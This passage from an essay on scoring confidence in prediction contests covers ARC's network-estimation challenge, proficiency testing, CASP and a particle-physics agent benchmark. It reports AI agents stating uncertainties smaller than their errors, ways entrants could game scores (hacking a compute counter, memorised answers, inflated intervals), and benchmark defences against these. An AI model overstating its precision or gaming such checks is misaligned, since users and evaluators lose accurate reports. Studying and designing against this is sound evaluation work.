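Another contest that year used confidence only to sort the answers. TREC KBA's *Streaming Slot Filling* (2014) planned to list each program's answers from most to least confident and calculate the average precision. The organiser goes down the list, notes at each correct answer what share of the answers so far are correct, and averages these shares. If two of three answers are correct, placing the wrong one last gives 1, placing it second gives 0.83 and placing it first gives 0.58. Dividing every confidence score by 100 does not change the order, so participants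 cannot gain by exaggerating, but they also have no reason to make a score of 0.7 mean 70%. By 2017 NIST had made the mean of this measure the main one in its own contest, according to its task description, NIST (2017).

### ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs a contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026, that does not require entrants to state their confidence. Entrants receive small neural networks with random weights, at first with eight hidden layers of 256 units each. Their algorithms must estimate each network's average output over random, normally distributed inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs, but ARC hopes for algorithms that work out the answer from the weights.

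AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, published by the company that hosts the contest, gives the ranking formula. For each network, the score is

squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

averaged over the networks, where C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower is better. An algorithm that exceeds the budget has all its estimates for that network replaced by zeros and gets a multiplier of 1. In AIcrowd's example, an average squared error of 0.000967 with 30% of the budget gives a score of 0.00029.

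The multiplier largely prevents entrants from winning just by sampling more inputs. With plain sampling, doubling the number of inputs halves the expected squared error but doubles C, so the expected score is the same anywhere between 10% and 100% of the budget. To improve on it, an entrant needs a better method. Answering zero everywhere gives a squared error of about 0.83. Two of the supplied example methods reduce this to 0.00075 and 0.000037, each with less than 1% of the budget.

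ARC does not say why it leaves out confidence, though it does say it is excited about making progress on "well-defined metrics". Its contest is unusually well suited to scoring by error alone. The organisers know the true averages almost exactly, because they computed them from a billion inputs per network. The answers are all of the same kind and on a similar scale. Above all, the organisers can run each algorithm on as many new networks as they like, so they can measure its typical error instead of asking the entrant to state it.

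Entrants could still cheat. ARC warns that they could hack the tool that counts their computation, for instance by changing counts held in memory, and makes them responsible for not doing so. ARC eventually wants to answer questions about advanced AI systems that nobody can settle by running the system on many inputs. Scoring by error alone may also be insufficient for that purpose, because someone relying on an estimate would need to know how far to trust it.

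### What users lose

When a benchmark ranks on error alone, a result can pass even though the accepted value lies far outside its stated uncertainty. Suppose the accepted concentration of a chemical is 50, the organiser's fixed standard deviation is 5, and a laboratory reports 56 with a standard uncertainty of 1. Its z score is 6/5, or 1.2, and organisers usually accept anything up to 2. Eurachem, a network of analytical chemistry organisations, describes an alternative, the zeta score, which divides the error by the combined uncertainty of the laboratory and the accepted value. If the accepted value has an uncertainty of 0.5, the zeta score is 5.4, so the laboratory is either biased or much too confident, which the z score doesn't show.

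*Is the z score sufficient to assess participants' performance in proficiency testing?* recommends assessing the stated uncertainty along with the z score. Replacing the z score with the zeta score would be a mistake, because a laboratory could get a zeta score of 0.6 for the same result by stating an uncertainty of 10.

*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* explains that people who use predicted protein structures often cut away the low-confidence parts first. One use is molecular replacement, in which researchers use a predicted structure to help work out a real one from X-ray data. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* ranked groups by how useful their structures would be for this, taking the stated errors into account, and then repeated the calculation with a constant error everywhere. For the top groups, the stated errors generally improved the score,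 which is good evidence that they contained information missing from the coordinates.

A second drawback is that participants may have no reason to take care over a number that nobody scores. SAMPL entrants did pay little attention to the uncertainties that the organisers left out of the rankings. But scoring confidence does not guarantee care or skill. Experts in the studies that Nane and Cooke analyse were overconfident even though the method used was designed to weight them partly by their calibration. None of these sources compares the same participants with and without a score for confidence, so the size of the effect is unknown.

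### HEP-Ex-Bench and the recomputed uncertainty

An organiser who doubts participants' error bars can sometimes recompute them. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for AI agents that analyse particle physics data. Each agent writes an analysis program using one public set of simulated collisions. The organisers then freeze the program and run it on hidden data sets, called sealed worlds, in which they have changed the true values and the detector's behaviour. In the HiggsLepMass task, the program must find the Higgs boson's mass and signal strength in 40 such worlds. An agent that has memorised the real mass, 125 GeV, will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

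In the benchmark's two tasks of this kind, the program has to hand over its statistical model as well as its answer. The model gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown quantities, so the organisers can fit it themselves and work out the estimate and σ that it implies. They score these refitted numbers instead of the reported ones. When the model implies a normal distribution, the penalty in each world is

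ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1),

where z is the pull and σ_ref is the uncertainty from an expert's analysis of the same world. This is the logarithmic score in another form.

Novák and colleagues average the penalty over the worlds and add a term for any bias that all the worlds share. They also add smaller penalties for faults such as a model that fits the data badly. If the total is Δ, the score is e^(−2Δ), which they report as a percentage of the expert's score. An accurate σ that is √2 times the expert's scores 50%, the same as the expert would get with half the data.

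#### Planted flaws

One of the smaller penalties, weighted 0.5, compares the agent's report with the refit. It is the gap between the two estimates, measured in refitted σs, plus the logarithm of the factor by which the reported σ is too small. A reported σ that is too large adds nothing to the penalty.

To test the benchmark, Novák and colleagues planted faults in the expert's own analysis. On HiggsLepMass, tripling every σ still left 88% of the expert's score, and understating every σ left 34%. These losses are mild because the fault was apparently only in the report. The model was still sound, so the refit recovered the right σ. An understated σ then costs only the penalty for disagreeing with the refit. For a σ three times too small, this multiplies the score by

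e^(−2 × 0.5 × ln 3) = 1/3.

This is very close to the published 34%, so the planted σs were probably about three times too small, although Novák and colleagues do not give the factor. Under the same formula, tripling σ should not lower the score, so the 12% loss must come from something else. If the organisers had scored the reported σs directly, the main penalty alone would have reduced the score to about 27% when σ was tripled and 0.3% when it was divided by three.

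A submission that reported a memorised value scored less than 1%. For example, if a submission reports 125 GeV and the refit gives 115 GeV with a σ of 1 GeV, the gap alone multiplies the score by e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Skipping detector calibration left a score of only 4%.

Someone who reads only an agent's report could still be misled, because the agent loses little by overstating σ. Publishing the refitted σ would prevent this. An agent gains nothing by building overconfidence into its model, because a model that implied a third of the correct σ would get the full penalty and score about 0.3%. The two calibration tasks have no model to refit, so they are scored directly on the reported uncertainties. On one of them, every flawed submission except one with fabricated data scored below 27%.

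Converting the average penalty into a percentage creates a small incentive to overstate confidence. The logarithmic score is proper, but an agent that maximizes the expected value of e^(−2Δ) can gain by taking a little more risk. With normal errors and 40 equally uncertain worlds, its best σ is about 1.4% too small. With ten worlds it is about 7% too small, and with one or two worlds the best σ is as close to zero as possible.

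#### How many worlds are enough

Novák and colleagues also used a simplified simulation to see how many worlds the benchmark needs. They compared the expert with seven flawed analyses, including two with σs three times too large or too small, one that always reported 125 GeV and one that crashed on half the worlds. When they scored a single world, a flawed analysis beat the expert up to 35% of the time. With ten worlds this fell to about 3% or less, and with 20 to under 0.5%.

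The real worlds are less independent than the simulated ones because the organisers built them from only 13 versions of the detector. An agent that handles one version badly may therefore fail in several worlds at once. To account for this, the organisers estimate the uncertainty of a score by resampling whole groups of worlds that share a version.

#### What the agents got wrong

Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert's score over the four tasks, GPT 6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Novák and colleagues split the main penalty into a part for precision and a part for pulls, so a reader can see where each agent lost points. Among analyses that reached at least 10% of the expert's score, the stated σ was far more often too small for the errors than too large. Many agents claimed to be as precise as the expert, but their errors were larger than they claimed.

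In a task about calibrating jets, which are sprays of particles, six analyses by Gemini 4 Argon beat the expert. Their corrections for the jet energy scale were about as accurate as the expert's, but their σs were about half as large. The expert had allowed for errors in the physics simulation, and the sealed worlds contained no such errors. That caution would be sensible with real data, so the higher scores do not show that the agents' σs would be better in a real experiment.

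### Between scoring confidence and ignoring it

An organiser can recompute the uncertainty only if participants submit a program or a model and the organiser has new data to run it on, so this would not work for a panel of experts. Organisers who have only a list of answers can use one of several weaker methods.

CASP ranks confidence separately. Participants have been able to state how reliable each part of a prediction is since the second contest, and *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities* describes how the seventh added a category for judging other people's models. In the sixteenth, Fadini and colleagues compared 54 groups by the difference between the LDDT they predicted for their own structures and the LDDT those structures achieved. A separate ranking keeps poor calibration from affecting the main result, but a group could do well in it by submitting shapeless structures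 and correctly predicting very low scores for them. Fadini and colleagues also measured how much the stated confidence would help researchers fit a structure to experimental data, and a shapeless structure would not do well on that measure.

Another option is to require acceptable calibration and then rank the qualifiers on accuracy. Cooke's method for combining experts uses such a cutoff and gives no weight to anyone below it. Nane and Cooke note that the theory requires a cutoff but does not determine its value. No cutoff works well on a small test. If participants must get at least eight hits from ten 90% intervals, a calibrated participant qualifies 93% of the time, but one whose true coverage is 70% also qualifies 38% of the time. With 100 independent questions and a minimum of 84 hits, those rates become 98% and 0.1%.

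A minimum number of hits does not stop deliberate gaming, because a participant can qualify with enormous intervals and then compete on the estimates. An upper limit on coverage would not help much, since nine enormous intervals and one deliberate miss give exactly 90% coverage. The organiser could instead require participants to beat the interval score of a simple reference method. Enormous intervals would then fail, although participants close to the cutoff would still have a reason to gamble.

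The simplest option is to publish coverage and average interval width without ranking anyone on them. Users still get the information, and only participants who want to look good in the published figures have an incentive to distort their intervals. But participants also have little incentive to improve them.

An organiser can also use conformal prediction to build intervals from a participant's past errors, which requires only the estimates and the true values. Every answer then gets the same margin, however uncertain the participant was about it. If participants also state a σ for each answer, the organiser can make the margin proportional to σ and use the past errors to set the ratio.
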